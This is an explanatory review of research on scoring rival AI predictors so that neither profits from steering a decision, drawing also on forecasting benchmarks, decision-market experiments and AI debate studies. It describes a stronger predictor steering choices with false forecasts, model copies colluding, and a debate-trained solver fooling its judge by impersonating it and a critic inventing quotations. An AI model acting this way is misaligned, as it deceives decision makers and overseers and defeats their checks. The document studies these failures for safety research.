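Asking only about success or failure removes the advantage in the depot example, but it doesn't help if the stronger predictor knows more about success itself. Suppose the weaker predictor gives B a 0.3 chance of success when the true chance is 0.5. The stronger one then has an advantage of 0.087 nats on B and can get B chosen under the optimistic-max rule by giving up 0.020 nats.

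Asking for too little information can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose the firm choosing its software should keep the old system, but it combines "exceeds target" with "meets target" and "minor failure" with "major failure", treating the two outcomes in each pair as equally likely. The old system then appears to be worth 7.40 and the new one 7.75, so the firm wrongly switches. If it combines only the two good outcomes, it still correctly keeps the old system.

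Hudson and colleagues, in their December 2026 paper, ask how to get predictors to work out which distinctions matter. They prove that no reward can reliably get a single predictor to do this. Sometimes the best list of outcomes has only one entry, because nothing the predictor could add would change the decision. The reward must therefore favour that list, so the predictor can submit it even when it is hiding something important.

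With two predictors, the decision maker can ask for a *second opinion*. The first predictor proposes a list of outcomes, and its rival may split some of the entries further. If the split changes the decision, the first predictor loses 4 points to its rival. This transfer always outweighs the rewards for a short list.

Suppose the first predictor gives the firm only two outcomes, "target met" and "failure", and the firm decides to buy the new system. The rival can then split "failure" into minor and major, which leads the firm to go back to the old system and earns the rival the 4 points. The first predictor does better if it offers all three outcomes from the start, because splitting them further wouldn't change the decision and would only lose the rival points.

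A longer version lets the first predictor give a rebuttal. This suits a decision maker who wants the shortest list that leads to the right choice, even if a misleading extra detail could temporarily change its mind.

Hudson and colleagues then combine the second opinion with zero-sum scoring. Two predictors with the same beliefs supply both the list and the forecasts. When their forecasts favour different actions, the mechanism greatly magnifies the difference between their accuracy scores, so neither predictor can profit by changing the decision with a false forecast.

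When the predictors are unequal, that magnification increases the reward for steering. Suppose the weaker predictor proposes "success" and "failure" in the depot example. The stronger one can add the depot to the list and report a chance of success just above 0.6 for B. The forecasts now favour different actions, and the stronger predictor's forecast for B is the more accurate one despite the lie. Its expected lead under the Brier score is 0.115, which the mechanism multiplies by about 59. It therefore expects about 6.8 points, plus the 4 points for changing the decision. Both rewards greatly exceed what it loses by making the list longer.

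The experiments test whether the mechanism produces short, useful lists. In one, a model chose which pixels of a handwritten digit to reveal to a second model that had to recognise the digit. After 400 training steps, the first model revealed an average of 34.9 pixels, and the second recognised more than 98.5% of the digits.

In another experiment, Claude Opus 5 proposed tests to help Claude Sonnet 5 decide which of two computer programs was better without seeing either one. Opus supplied nearly 14 tests on average when the prompt just asked for tests. Insisting on brevity cut this to just under 2 but made the tests less useful. Prompts that told Opus to act as if the mechanism were scoring it led to shorter lists and more accurate decisions than the ordinary prompts did.

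Hudson and colleagues also trained eight smaller models on the mechanism's rewards. Six learned to propose fewer tests, and accuracy fell significantly in only one of the eight. Because one model played every expert, these experiments couldn't test the effect of unequal knowledge among experts.

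## What training experiments show, and whether two predictors can be kept equal

Hudson's 2025 paper also tests zero-sum scoring by training small neural networks in an artificial decision problem. One training method gives the two predictors slightly different forecasts, and Hudson takes the results as evidence that unequal information doesn't lead to dishonest reports. But the differences were random, so neither predictor had a lasting advantage on particular actions.

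### An artificial decision problem

The decision maker chooses among eight actions, and there are eight possible outcomes. Eight variables, called the *context*, describe the situation. A neural network with random weights takes the context and an action and outputs the true probability of each outcome. The predictor is another network, trained to forecast those probabilities.

The decision maker has randomly generated values and judges each action by its most favourable report. It then chooses at random using a *softmax*, which makes an action's probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its expected value. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, for example, it takes the better one 73% of the time. A small change in a forecast therefore changes each action's probability only slightly.

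That smoothness matters because networks learn by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts their weights to improve the score. Hudson made these adjustments account for the forecast's effect on the decision. A network could then raise its score either by forecasting better or by making a predictable action more likely. Developers would not normally train a predictor this way, but it builds an incentive to steer the decision into the training.

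Hudson compared three training methods. In the first, with no intervention, a single network received its own log score. In the "exact" method, the network received its score minus that of an identical copy, and the training treated the copy's forecasts as fixed. The third method used *dropout*, which randomly switches off some of a network's internal units, so running the same network twice gives two slightly different forecasts. Hudson trained these two versions against each other.

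For example, suppose a network's forecasts score −0.8 nats on average for action A and −1.0 for action B. If the network is trained alone, moving one percentage point of the decision maker's choices from B to A raises its expected score by 0.002 nats, so training pushes it to make A look better than B. If it is trained against an exact copy, both scores rise by 0.002, so the difference between them doesn't change and the push disappears. Now suppose dropout leaves one version averaging −1.0 on B and the other −1.2, while both average −0.8 on A. The more accurate version gains 0.002 nats on the other for each percentage point moved from A to B, and the less accurate version gains the same amount for each point moved from B to A.

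### What the networks learned

The network trained alone became the most accurate on the actions the decision maker took, because it had influenced the choice. Its average accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, at which point the decision maker's utility stopped improving.

Hudson explains that the problem compounds during training. The worse the network's forecast for an action, the more it gains by discouraging that action. The network also has less incentive to improve the forecast if doing so would make the decision maker more likely to take the action.

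Under both zero-sum methods, accuracy kept rising, both on the chosen actions and across all actions, and so did the decision maker's utility. The differences from the lone network were statistically significant. The paper shows these results in graphs and doesn't state the effect sizes in its text.

These results support the theory, but the results for the exact copy follow almost directly from the training formula. The experiment confirms that removing the incentive removes the behaviour in this setting. It doesn't show how two predictors would behave if they reasoned strategically about each other.

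A second experiment started with a network that had already learned to steer. Hudson compared the two zero-sum methods with training that ignored the forecast's effect on the decision, much like training on historical data. The exact method performed about the same as this training, as the cancellation would suggest. With dropout, the network unlearned the steering faster, became more accurate and produced higher utility.

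Dropout had a statistically significant advantage over the simpler training but not over the exact copy. Since dropout and the exact copy train the network in nearly the same way, the extra benefit of dropout is probably not much larger than the variation between runs.

Hudson has offered two speculative explanations for it. In the 2024 preprint, Hudson suggested that dropout led the decision maker to try a wider range of actions. In the 2025 paper, Hudson suggested instead that the more accurate version has an incentive to get an action chosen.

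If the 2025 explanation is right, the accuracy advantage was helping the decision maker. A network that has learned to steer the decision maker understates how good some actions are. When dropout by chance makes one version's forecast for such an action both more accurate and more favourable, that version gains if the decision maker takes the action more often. The same incentive can therefore correct a false forecast or produce one, depending on where the accuracy advantage lies.

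Hudson also varied the design. In some runs, the decision maker averaged the reports instead of using the most favourable one, or chose only among actions with above-median expected utility. Other runs used the Brier score, more than two predictors, or a network first trained on historical data. None of these changes made a major difference.

### Did the experiments test unequal information?

Hudson acknowledges that the theory assumes equal information, but writes that the experiments showed relaxing this assumption "does not result in dishonesty". Hudson also commented on the project's Manifund funding page, *Avoiding incentives for performative prediction in AI*, that private information made no difference in the toy model. The claim seems to rest on dropout, since none of the other methods and checks described in the paper give the predictors different beliefs.

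Dropout is a poor test of the incentive to steer. Both versions see all eight context variables, and each is ahead only by chance. A version that forecasts action B well in one training step may forecast it badly in the next, so it has no dependable lead from which it could learn to favour B. The two versions also share their weights, so training that teaches one to promote an action at the other's expense changes both.

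In the same comment, Hudson points out that two dropout versions of one model have the same information, which makes the missing theory less urgent. This is a reasonable argument for using dropout, but it also means the experiment didn't test predictors with private information.

A better test would use two separate networks and permanently hide two of the eight context variables from one of them. The experimenter could set the true probabilities so that the hidden variables affect only four of the actions. The stronger predictor would then have a lasting advantage on those four, and the experimenter could measure how often the decision maker chose one of them.

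The results should be compared with those from honest predictors that have the same unequal information, because the optimistic rule can distort the choice even when both predictors are honest. Suppose one of the four actions has either a 0.8 or a 0.2 chance of success, with equal probability, depending on a hidden variable. The stronger predictor reports the true chance, while the weaker one always reports 0.5. The decision maker uses the higher report, so it treats the action as having a 0.8 or a 0.5 chance and takes it too often.

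A control experiment could hide variables that affect all eight actions about equally. The stronger predictor would still win, but it would gain little by steering the decision maker towards particular actions. It would be good evidence of steering if choices shifted towards the four actions only when the advantage was concentrated on them. The experimenter could also run the test once with the weaker predictor fixed to report honestly and once with it able to learn, to measure how much of the steering its learning cancels.

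The result would depend heavily on how strongly the decision maker favors the option that looks better. In the depot example, A has a 0.6 chance of success and B a 0.5 chance. Suppose that success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and the weaker predictor is honest.

| Decision maker | Chance of taking B if both are honest | Stronger predictor's best report for B | Chance of taking B after that report |
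|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 47.5% | 0.58 | 49.6% |
| Softmax with values multiplied by 20 | 12% | 0.72 | 91% |

With the ordinary softmax, steering changes the choice probability by only about two percentage points, which an experiment could easily miss. Finding no steering with such an indecisive decision maker would be weak evidence about one that nearly always takes the best-looking action.

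As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of Hudson's toy experiments or run a training experiment with deliberately unequal predictors. Hudson's original plan on Manifund included experiments on incomplete information. In an early 2024 update, Hudson said computer science professors had advised that modelling different information was complex enough for a separate paper.

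Principled Agents, the research nonprofit Hudson founded, was raising money in late 2026 to work on goals that would be safe for powerful AI to pursue. Its funding page lists the 2025 paper among the nonprofit's main results but doesn't mention a follow-up with unequal predictors.

### Copies of one model

If unequal predictors are the problem, developers could try to keep them equal, most simply by using the same model twice. One commenter on Hudson and Treutlein's 2023 proposal, after discussions with Caspar Oesterheld, saw no reason in principle why the two predictors couldn't share weights. Both have the same objective, so neither needs to specialise. Sharing weights also avoids training a second model from scratch, which would roughly double the cost.

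Two copies of a model with the same weights can still have different information. If they search the web separately before forecasting, one may find something the other misses. To keep them equal, a developer would have to give both copies the same inputs and make sure that neither could gather more information alone.

The commenter also pointed out that training is difficult because a decision maker who always takes the best-looking action switches abruptly between actions as forecasts change, while gradient descent uses only the effects of tiny changes. Suppose that in Othman and Sandholm's example both copies report 0.20 for the 50% action, so the decision maker takes the 25% action. Raising the false forecast from 0.20 to 0.21 doesn't change that choice, so training gets no signal to correct the forecast.

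A copy that reported 0.26 for the better action would cause that action to be chosen and earn about 0.092 nats, so training could move away from the false reports if it tried larger changes. The commenter suggested exploring all the actions or using a search method that makes larger random changes. The softmax in Hudson's experiments avoids this problem because even a tiny change in a forecast affects the choice slightly.

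### Perturbed inputs

Another commenter proposed giving two instances of the same model slightly different inputs. For example, a film recommender might predict a user's next rating from 1,000 earlier ones. For each instance, the developer would alter ten randomly chosen ratings, perhaps changing four stars to five. Neither instance would then have an expected advantage over the other on any particular film. Randomly altering the network's internal activations, much as dropout does, would have a similar effect.

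Hudson agreed that training a model against itself would be ideal, but worried that small perturbations could have discontinuous effects and that predictors might distort their forecasts in anticipation. For example, if the model forecasts 4.00 stars for one film and 3.99 for another, altering a few past ratings could reverse that order and change which film the user watches.

The user's choice would then carry some information about the other instance's altered inputs. As in the two-factory supplier example, each instance would do best to report what it would believe after learning the choice. Smaller perturbations should reduce this distortion, but nobody has worked out how small they would need to be.

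### Training that closes gaps

Hudson and Treutlein originally hoped that two models trained together from the same starting level would stay roughly equal, because competition would close any small gaps. Hudson later agreed with a commenter that gradient descent pushes the models toward equality, but cautioned that nobody knew how small a gap had to be to prevent steering, and that the gap at the start of training could be large.

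Steering can help close the gap between the predictors, because it leads the decision maker to the actions on which the weaker predictor has most to learn. In the film example, the weaker predictor starts with an error of 0.6 on *Pulp Fiction*, which the user is 0.1 less likely to enjoy than the other film. Under the Brier score, steering benefits the stronger predictor as long as that error is more than 0.1. If each viewing removes a tenth of the remaining error, the user watches the worse film eighteen times before the error falls below 0.1.

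How large a gap is safe depends on how close the options are. If the two films' chances differed by only 0.01, an error of just over 0.01 would be enough to make steering worthwhile, though the user would also lose less by watching the wrong film. Training the predictors on historical data before they influence any decisions would reduce the starting gap without exposing users to steering.

However long the two predictors train, the stronger one keeps its advantage if the weaker one lacks the necessary information. In the depot example, the weaker predictor can learn that each depot handles half the deliveries under action B, but it can't learn which depot will handle the next one.

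In 2024, Hudson suggested that comparably capable models might at least have similar beliefs, which would make it hard for either to guess where it had an advantage over the other. The expected gain from steering might then be too small to justify a false forecast. Hudson regarded this as a stopgap and didn't expect it to work for sufficiently powerful models.

### Copies that expect to think alike

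Identical copies raise a different problem if they reason about each other. Suppose both report 0.20 for the 50% action and are considering whether to report the truth. A copy that treats its rival's report as fixed expects to gain 0.223 nats by reporting 0.50. But a copy might reason that its rival, having the same weights and inputs, will always make the same report it does. Both rewards would then be zero whether the copies lied or told the truth, so neither would have any reason to be honest.

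Under *causal decision theory*, an agent should consider only what its choice would cause, which leads to the first kind of reasoning. One copy's report doesn't cause the other's, so each copy should treat its rival's report as fixed and correct the lie. Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent counts its choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, so each copy treats its rival's report as linked to its own. *Functional decision theory* also links the reports, because the agent asks what would happen if the reasoning both copies share produced a given answer.

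Hudson therefore noted in 2024 that using copies works if the copies follow causal decision theory, and that ensuring models follow it, and keep following it, is an open problem.

Leading AI models don't usually favour causal decision theory when asked. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take a closed box alone or take both the box and a small, visible prize. A reliable predictor has already put a larger prize in the box, but only if it foresaw that the player would take the box alone. Causal decision theory says to take both, because the choice can't change what is already in the box. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reports that all seven models tested, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, took only the closed box.

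More recent models also seem to favour linking. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 answers.

Training can change these views. In the same study, researchers trained the model Kimi K2.6 on games against copies of itself. Each copy earned one point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, it earned two points and the other lost one. The training reinforced responses that scored above the average for a group of responses from the same model. A response that cooperated could never beat that average, so training favoured defection and the causal reasoning behind it.

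After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory was correct. On a separate set of 130 questions, 24 answers moved from favouring only evidential decision theory to favouring only causal decision theory, and two moved the other way.

Zero-sum training might have a similar effect, since it also rewards a copy for doing better than its rival. But the Kimi study used a simplified setting designed to make the effect easy to observe, and it cautions that other training could easily override the change. Hudson's toy experiments can't settle the matter, because the training formula treated the rival's forecasts as fixed, so the networks never had to account for whether their choices were linked.

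### Collusion between copies

Because their scores sum to zero, linked copies would need a reason other than their scores to mislead the decision maker together. Hudson and Treutlein warned in 2023 that two models might cooperate if they hadn't learned to care only about their scores. They thought this less likely under zero-sum scoring, which doesn't reward a model for changing the situations it will face later and so gives it less reason to develop long-term plans.

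Evidence that learning systems collude comes mostly from games in which both players can profit. *Self-Play q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* proves that simple learning programs playing repeatedly against themselves can, under broad conditions, learn to cooperate instead of always defecting. They do this by repeating their last move after a good result and switching after a bad one. Cooperation raises both players' scores in that game, so the proof doesn't apply to a contest in which one predictor's gain is the other's loss.

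One commenter on the 2023 proposal argued that effective training would prevent regular collusion. Whenever both copies lie about which action is better, a copy that tries an honest report earns more, and training reinforces the change. To keep colluding, the copies would have to interfere with their training or avoid trying the honest reports it would reward. Collusion could then happen only rarely, or in a burst before training eliminated it.

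That argument covers only behaviour during training. If the copies colluded in one decision in a million, they might not do so until after training had ended, when nothing would correct them.

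## Evidence from AI forecasters, decision markets and AI debates

No training experiment has tested unequal predictors, so evidence about steering has to come from related settings. Tests of AI forecasters measure how unequal predictors can be. Market experiments measure how often people distort forecasts when they can profit from it, and debates between language models put AI systems in direct competition.

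### How unequal AI forecasters are

*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI agents on 1,417 questions about events in late 2025, such as court rulings, government decisions and elections. The agents searched a frozen collection of web pages saved before the outcomes were known, whereas live tests such as ForecastBench, Prophet Arena and Metaculus's AI series have to wait for the events to happen. The same four models also forecast from research summaries, without doing their own searches.

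| Model | Average squared error, own research | Average squared error, research supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

A forecaster who always gave the overall frequency of "yes" would have an error of about 0.20 (lower is better). When the agents did their own research, Opus's lead over each of the others was statistically significant. Developers have since released stronger models, but these questions can't fairly test a model whose training data run past October 2025. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, seemed to draw on later knowledge.

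An average Brier score gap of 0.010 could create a strong incentive to steer or none at all. Liptay and colleagues point out that such a gap could come from a 10-point advantage on every question or a 50-point advantage on one question in 25. Only the 50-point advantage, which is worth 0.25 on each question where it occurs, would reward steering, and only if the stronger predictor could recognise those questions.

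Opus led when the agents searched for themselves, but Gemini did better when both were given the same research summaries. Much of Opus's lead therefore probably came from finding information that the others missed. An agent that finds an obscure but decisive document has some evidence that its rival hasn't seen it, so it could identify its advantage without looking at past scores.

Giving every model the same research narrowed the gap between best and worst from 0.034 to 0.022. A developer who pairs models from different companies can't make them equal just by giving them the same inputs. Even successive versions of one model differ. With identical research and a more detailed prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.129 and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 0.138.

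Some of a stronger forecaster's advantages may also depend on the subject of the question. Liptay and colleagues built a forecaster that outperformed Opus on the 1,367 questions they compared, scoring 0.119 to Opus's 0.130 (lower is better). Human experts reviewed 130 of Opus's worst forecasts, judged either by the outcome or by comparison with the stronger system, and found serious reasoning errors in 24. Opus often misjudged what political and business leaders had an incentive to do, or whether they would carry out their stated plans.

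In one case, a Nigerian university union had threatened an indefinite strike. Opus took the threat largely at face value and gave a 72% chance of a new strike, while the stronger forecaster treated it as bargaining and gave 30%. The union did not strike. If 30% was the true chance, the stronger forecaster had an expected Brier advantage of about 0.18. A predictor that knew its rival took threats literally could gain a similar advantage on other labor disputes. But the experts looked only at forecasts that had gone badly, so we can't tell from the review how large Opus's disadvantage is across all questions of this kind.

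A well-calibrated rival can still be a poor match for a stronger predictor. Grok's agent was the best calibrated of the four, meaning that its probabilities came closest to how often events happened, but it was the worst at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Liptay and colleagues compare it to a meteorologist who always forecasts London's usual chance of rain. Like Hudson's uninformed rival, such a forecaster would leave a stronger predictor with some preference for predictable outcomes. If it gave every action a 0.3 chance of success, the stronger predictor's Brier advantage would be zero on an action whose true chance was 0.3, but 0.0625 on one whose true chance was 0.05.

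Two runs of the same agent can differ as well. Liptay and colleagues ran Opus eight times on each of 200 hard questions, and on 38% of them the forecasts fell on both sides of 50%. One question was whether Brazil's lower house would pass a recycling and waste bill. In the first run, Opus made 17 searches without finding that Brazil was about to host a UN climate summit, which gave the government a reason to hurry. In the second run, Opus found out about the summit, but the forecast rose only from 30% to 35%.

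If two copies of one model search separately, the luckier copy could notice such an advantage before it reports, which it couldn't do with the random differences that dropout creates.

These results show that AI forecasters differ in skill and make it plausible that they could sometimes tell where those differences lie. They don't show any forecaster exploiting the differences. The agents forecast single events, not the consequences of alternative actions, and nobody acted on their answers. Liptay and colleagues suggest adding conditional questions to a later version.

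### Traders who wanted only a profit

The closest test of steering motivated by rewards for accuracy used human traders. In *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017) gave traders no stake in the decision. Traders could earn money only by improving the price in whichever market ended up counting.

The experiment used two urns, each holding 100 balls, of which either 32 or 68 were black. A computer acted as the decision maker, with the goal of drawing a black ball. It ran one market on each urn, drew from the urn with the higher final price and cancelled all bets on the other. The traders knew how many black balls each urn held.

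Suppose the better urn has 68 black balls and a starting price of 65%, while the worse one has 32 and a starting price of 60%. If a trader honestly corrects both prices, the computer draws from the better urn, and the trader expects to earn 0.002 nats for moving its price from 65% to 68%. If the trader instead pushes the better urn's price below 32%, the computer draws from the worse urn, and the trader expects to earn 0.160 nats for moving that urn's price from 60% to 32%.

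Teschner and colleagues made it easy for traders to discover that steering the decision could pay. They excluded recruits who failed a test on the rules, nearly half of the total, and the trading screen displayed the expected payout in each market. Where steering paid more than honest trading, it paid about five times as much on average.

In the first experiment, 398 people each traded alone for eight rounds. When steering was profitable and prices determined the draw, the errors in the two final prices added up to about 5.7 points more than in a control group, where the computer drew from both urns and the errors totaled about 33 points. In rounds where steering wasn't profitable, there was no significant difference. Across all rounds, the worse urn ended with the higher price 21.8% of the time, compared with 17.4% in the control group.

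Some people do steer for profit alone, but far fewer than the incentive would suggest. Teschner and colleagues say that they too felt tempted to trade honestly during trial runs, because investors are used to pushing a price towards what they believe. An AI system trained on its score might not have this habit, so the small effect in people is only weak evidence that AI predictors would rarely steer.

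Another group traded under a rule that made the computer more likely, but not certain, to draw from the urn with the higher price. Prices were about as misleading as before, and the added randomness led the computer to draw from the worse urn 40.2% of the time. Teschner and colleagues conclude that randomising does more harm than good, but they also say that traders still had an incentive to manipulate under this rule. The result therefore doesn't count against Chen and colleagues' method, which divides payments by the probability of each action in order to remove that incentive.

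The second experiment put traders in pairs. In the 283 rounds where steering was profitable, price errors were 0.6 points smaller when prices determined the draw than when the draw was random. The standard error was 5.0 points, so the data are also compatible with an increase of up to about 9 points, which is more than the effect Teschner and colleagues found among lone traders. Their conclusion that a second trader eliminates manipulation is therefore too strong.

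Both members of each pair also knew what was in the urns. If one pushed down the price of the better urn, the other could profit by pushing it back up. This closely resembles the mechanism in Hudson's theorem, and the result gives some support to the theorem's prediction for equally informed rivals. It doesn't test what happens when a rival doesn't know the better urn's contents and so can't recognise a false price.

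A trader who moves the price last can also escape correction. Teschner and colleagues mention the American Civics Exchange, which awarded monthly prizes based on the current value of traders' holdings. In the first month, traders moved prices just before the deadline, when nobody had time to respond. The exchange then switched to a random closing time. These traders were trying to win prizes rather than influence a political decision. AI predictors that report simultaneously, as in Hudson's contest, would have no last move to exploit.

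### How long a false price lasts

Traders can be slow to correct a manipulated price even when they have plenty of time. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) placed bets on Manifold, a site where users at the time traded a currency they could donate to charity. They randomly assigned 817 markets to have the price raised by 5 percentage points, lowered by 5 points or left alone. They wanted to see how other traders would respond, and weren't seeking a particular decision or a profit.

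The bets opened a gap of about 10 points between the raised and lowered markets. The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Each bet cost at most the equivalent of two dollars. A follow-up in 110 markets where traders could exchange the currency for dollars gave broadly similar results.

Small false movements in such prices could have misled a decision maker who used them. Suppose two policies differ by 3 points and somebody raises the price of the worse one by 5. At the average rates that Rasooly and Rozzi observed, about 3.7 points of that increase would remain after a week and 3.4 after a month, so the worse policy would still look better. After 60 days, only 2.8 points would remain, and the better policy would again have the higher price.

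Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders. In a week, they moved back 33% of the way in markets with at least the median number of traders and 17% in the others. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus recovered by 47%, against 23% for the rest, though this difference could be due to chance. An independent forecast probably helps because it gives traders less reason to treat the false price as information. In Rasooly and Rozzi's mathematical model, a price doesn't recover at all if traders adopt it as their own belief.

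A weaker predictor that learns from the stronger one's reports could fail to correct them for the same reason. But the experiment can't show whether anybody would choose to create a false price. On Manifold, traders who correct a price get paid when the event is settled. A conditional market refunds their bets if the decision maker rejects the action it is conditional on, so correction might be slower in a decision market.

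### Manipulators who wanted a particular decision

*Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) studied people who cared what the decision maker chose. Each session had eight traders and four managers. One of three possible states of the world was true, and a different policy was right for each. Each trader was told that one of the two false states was false. Half were told about one and half about the other, so together they had enough information to identify the true state.

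The managers saw only the prices at which the traders bought and sold contracts on the three states, and then voted. Each manager earned 400 units if they adopted the right policy, lost 400 if they adopted a wrong one, and earned 100 if they kept the status quo. In some rounds, two of the traders would receive 1,000 units if the managers adopted one particular wrong policy. In half the sessions, everybody knew whether these manipulators were present. In the other half, the managers and the remaining traders knew only that there was a 50% chance that manipulators were present.

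| | True state had the highest price | Managers adopted the right policy |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulators, and everybody knew | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| No manipulators, but managers were unsure | 95.2% | 76.2% |
| Manipulators, and everybody knew | 75% | 58.9% |
| Manipulators, but managers were unsure | 68% | 42.9% |

The manipulators made prices less informative, and suspicion separately led managers to make worse decisions. In the second row of the table, prices were as reliable as in the first, but managers often ignored them. Following the highest price would have earned 374 units on average, compared with 237 for the managers' actual votes.

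When manipulators were present, the votes were worth less than the 100 units from keeping the status quo. Managers sometimes voted against the market even when its prices gave a clear signal. In rounds with manipulators, the highest price was at least four times the second highest in 28 markets, and it correctly indicated the truth in 25 of them.

A decision maker who learns that one predictor has an incentive to steer could make the same mistake and discard good forecasts along with distorted ones. In the depot example, the stronger predictor's forecast for the depot is right even when its forecast for success is false.

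The manipulators in Choo and colleagues' study could afford to lose money on their trades because the wrong policy paid them so much. This makes them a poor model of a predictor whose only goal is accuracy. When such a predictor steers the decision maker with a false forecast, it loses some of its lead over the rival, which limits how far it can exaggerate. The results are more relevant to an AI adviser that has acquired goals of its own.

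### The dispute over futarchy

Both kinds of motive appear in the debate over *futarchy*, Robin Hanson's proposal to use conditional markets to choose government policy. The public would agree on a measure of national welfare, and the government would adopt a policy if market prices implied that welfare would be higher with it than without it.

Critics' main objection to decision markets applies even if nobody cares which policy wins. A price for welfare "if the government builds a giant monument" reflects what that decision would reveal about the economy as well as what the monument would do. If traders think only a prosperous country would approve such a waste, they will expect higher welfare given approval, even though they all know the monument does slight harm. The higher price then leads to approval. Every trader can be honest, so this is not steering, but it resembles the two-factory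 supplier problem, in which the choice also carried information.

Hanson argues that such cases become rare if market prices determine the decision, because officials' private knowledge can no longer influence it. Critics reply that traders' expectations about the economy can still create the link. A drawback that matters more here is that the more closely the decision follows the prices, the more power traders have to choose which bets will count. The impossibility theorem for decision markets applies when decisions follow prices, and Teschner and colleagues' lone traders manipulated prices under the same condition.

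Other traders might want a particular policy for its own sake. Suppose a government chooses between two contractors by coin flip 1% of the time and settles bets only in those cases. In the other 99% of cases, officials pick the contractor with the higher market price 80% of the time. A contractor that keeps its own price higher is therefore picked by officials in about 79% of all cases, but its bets count only in the 0.5% of cases where it wins the coin flip. For a contract worth $1 million, it could risk about $158 million on false bets and still expect to come out ahead.

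Honest traders could profit by betting against this contractor, but they would have to tie up a lot of money in bets that almost never count. One suggested solution is to let them put up collateral that has value only if the coin chooses that contractor, so a dollar of it would cost about half a cent. Dividing payments by the chance of settlement would also make a false price more expensive for the contractor, whose rare losses would be 200 times larger. Organisations have rarely tried futarchy at scale, so this dispute is mostly about what traders would rationally do.

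### Debates between language models

In AI safety research, a *debate* is a contest in which two AI systems argue before a judge that may be less capable than they are. Researchers hope each system will expose the other's errors, much as Hudson hopes rival predictors will correct false forecasts.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model both as a solver, which answered a mathematics problem, and as a critic, which argued that the answer was wrong. A weaker model judged the answer eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's was the remaining share. The two rewards always add up to one, so the incentives are the same as in a zero-sum game.

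Kenton and colleagues also trained a solver without a critic. It learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that impersonated the judge, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one, and the gain lasted through much more training. A solver trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

The competition worked only after Kenton and colleagues balanced it. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Limiting critics to 150 words fixed this. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and accused the solver of misreading the problem. Telling the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because training rewarded it for attacking them.

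Preliminary runs with a critic that did not learn alongside the solver did no better than runs with no critic. A weaker predictor may therefore stop protecting the decision maker from a stronger one's steering if it stops improving. This evidence is only suggestive, because who could win depended on the judge's mistakes rather than on differences in knowledge about the future.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied what a judge needs to benefit from debate, without training any of the models. A strong model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. Adding the critic improved the judge's accuracy by 7 to 16 points for three of five combinations of models, on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and made no difference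 for the other two.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one of the failures, the judge verified the answer in 67–82% of the reviewed cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It had begun to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five combinations.

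*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also found mixed results for AI judges. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall was not quite statistically significant. A second adviser may therefore make some judges less accurate.

These findings carry over poorly to conditional predictions in one respect. A judge can check a line of mathematics or run through a program, but a decision maker cannot check forecasts for actions that were not taken.

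### Debaters of unequal strength

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) notes that most debate experiments use evenly matched debaters, often two copies of one model, and recommends giving the two sides different tasks. One would defend a solution, and the other would look for flaws and estimate the probability that each supporting claim is true. The rewards would depend on those estimates, which would bring debate somewhat closer to forecasting.

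An exception is *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), which set four models against one another. OpenAI's o3 had a better than 60% chance of beating each of the others (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o). The models were generally more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed, but the difference was relatively small for o3, the strongest debater.

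Persuasion alone isn't enough to win Hudson's contest. Exaggerating the chosen action's chance of success lowers a predictor's expected score even if the decision maker believes every word, because the score depends on what happens. A debater is rewarded for what the judge believes, so it isn't penalized for a lie the judge accepts. Evidence from debates therefore overstates a predictor's incentive to lie about the matter being judged.

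These studies also gave debaters no opportunity to steer, because the researchers chose the problems. A debater that was unusually good at geometry, for example, could not arrange to argue about geometry. To test whether a stronger debater would steer towards problems that favour it, a study would have to let the debaters' statements determine which problem came next.

### A more direct test

Each kind of evidence lacks a different part of the problem. The AI forecasters had unequal knowledge but no decision to influence. The paired traders had a decision to influence, but neither knew more than the other. The debaters were not predicting an outcome. Researchers could combine unequal knowledge, a decision and a predictable outcome by adapting Teschner and colleagues' urn experiment for two AI models.

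Both models would know that urn A has 60 black balls out of 100. Urn B would have either 50 or 10 black balls out of 100, with equal probability, and only the stronger model would know which. The weaker model's honest forecast of drawing a black ball from urn B would therefore be 0.30. The decision maker would draw from the urn with the most favourable report, and each model would earn its own Brier score minus the other's.

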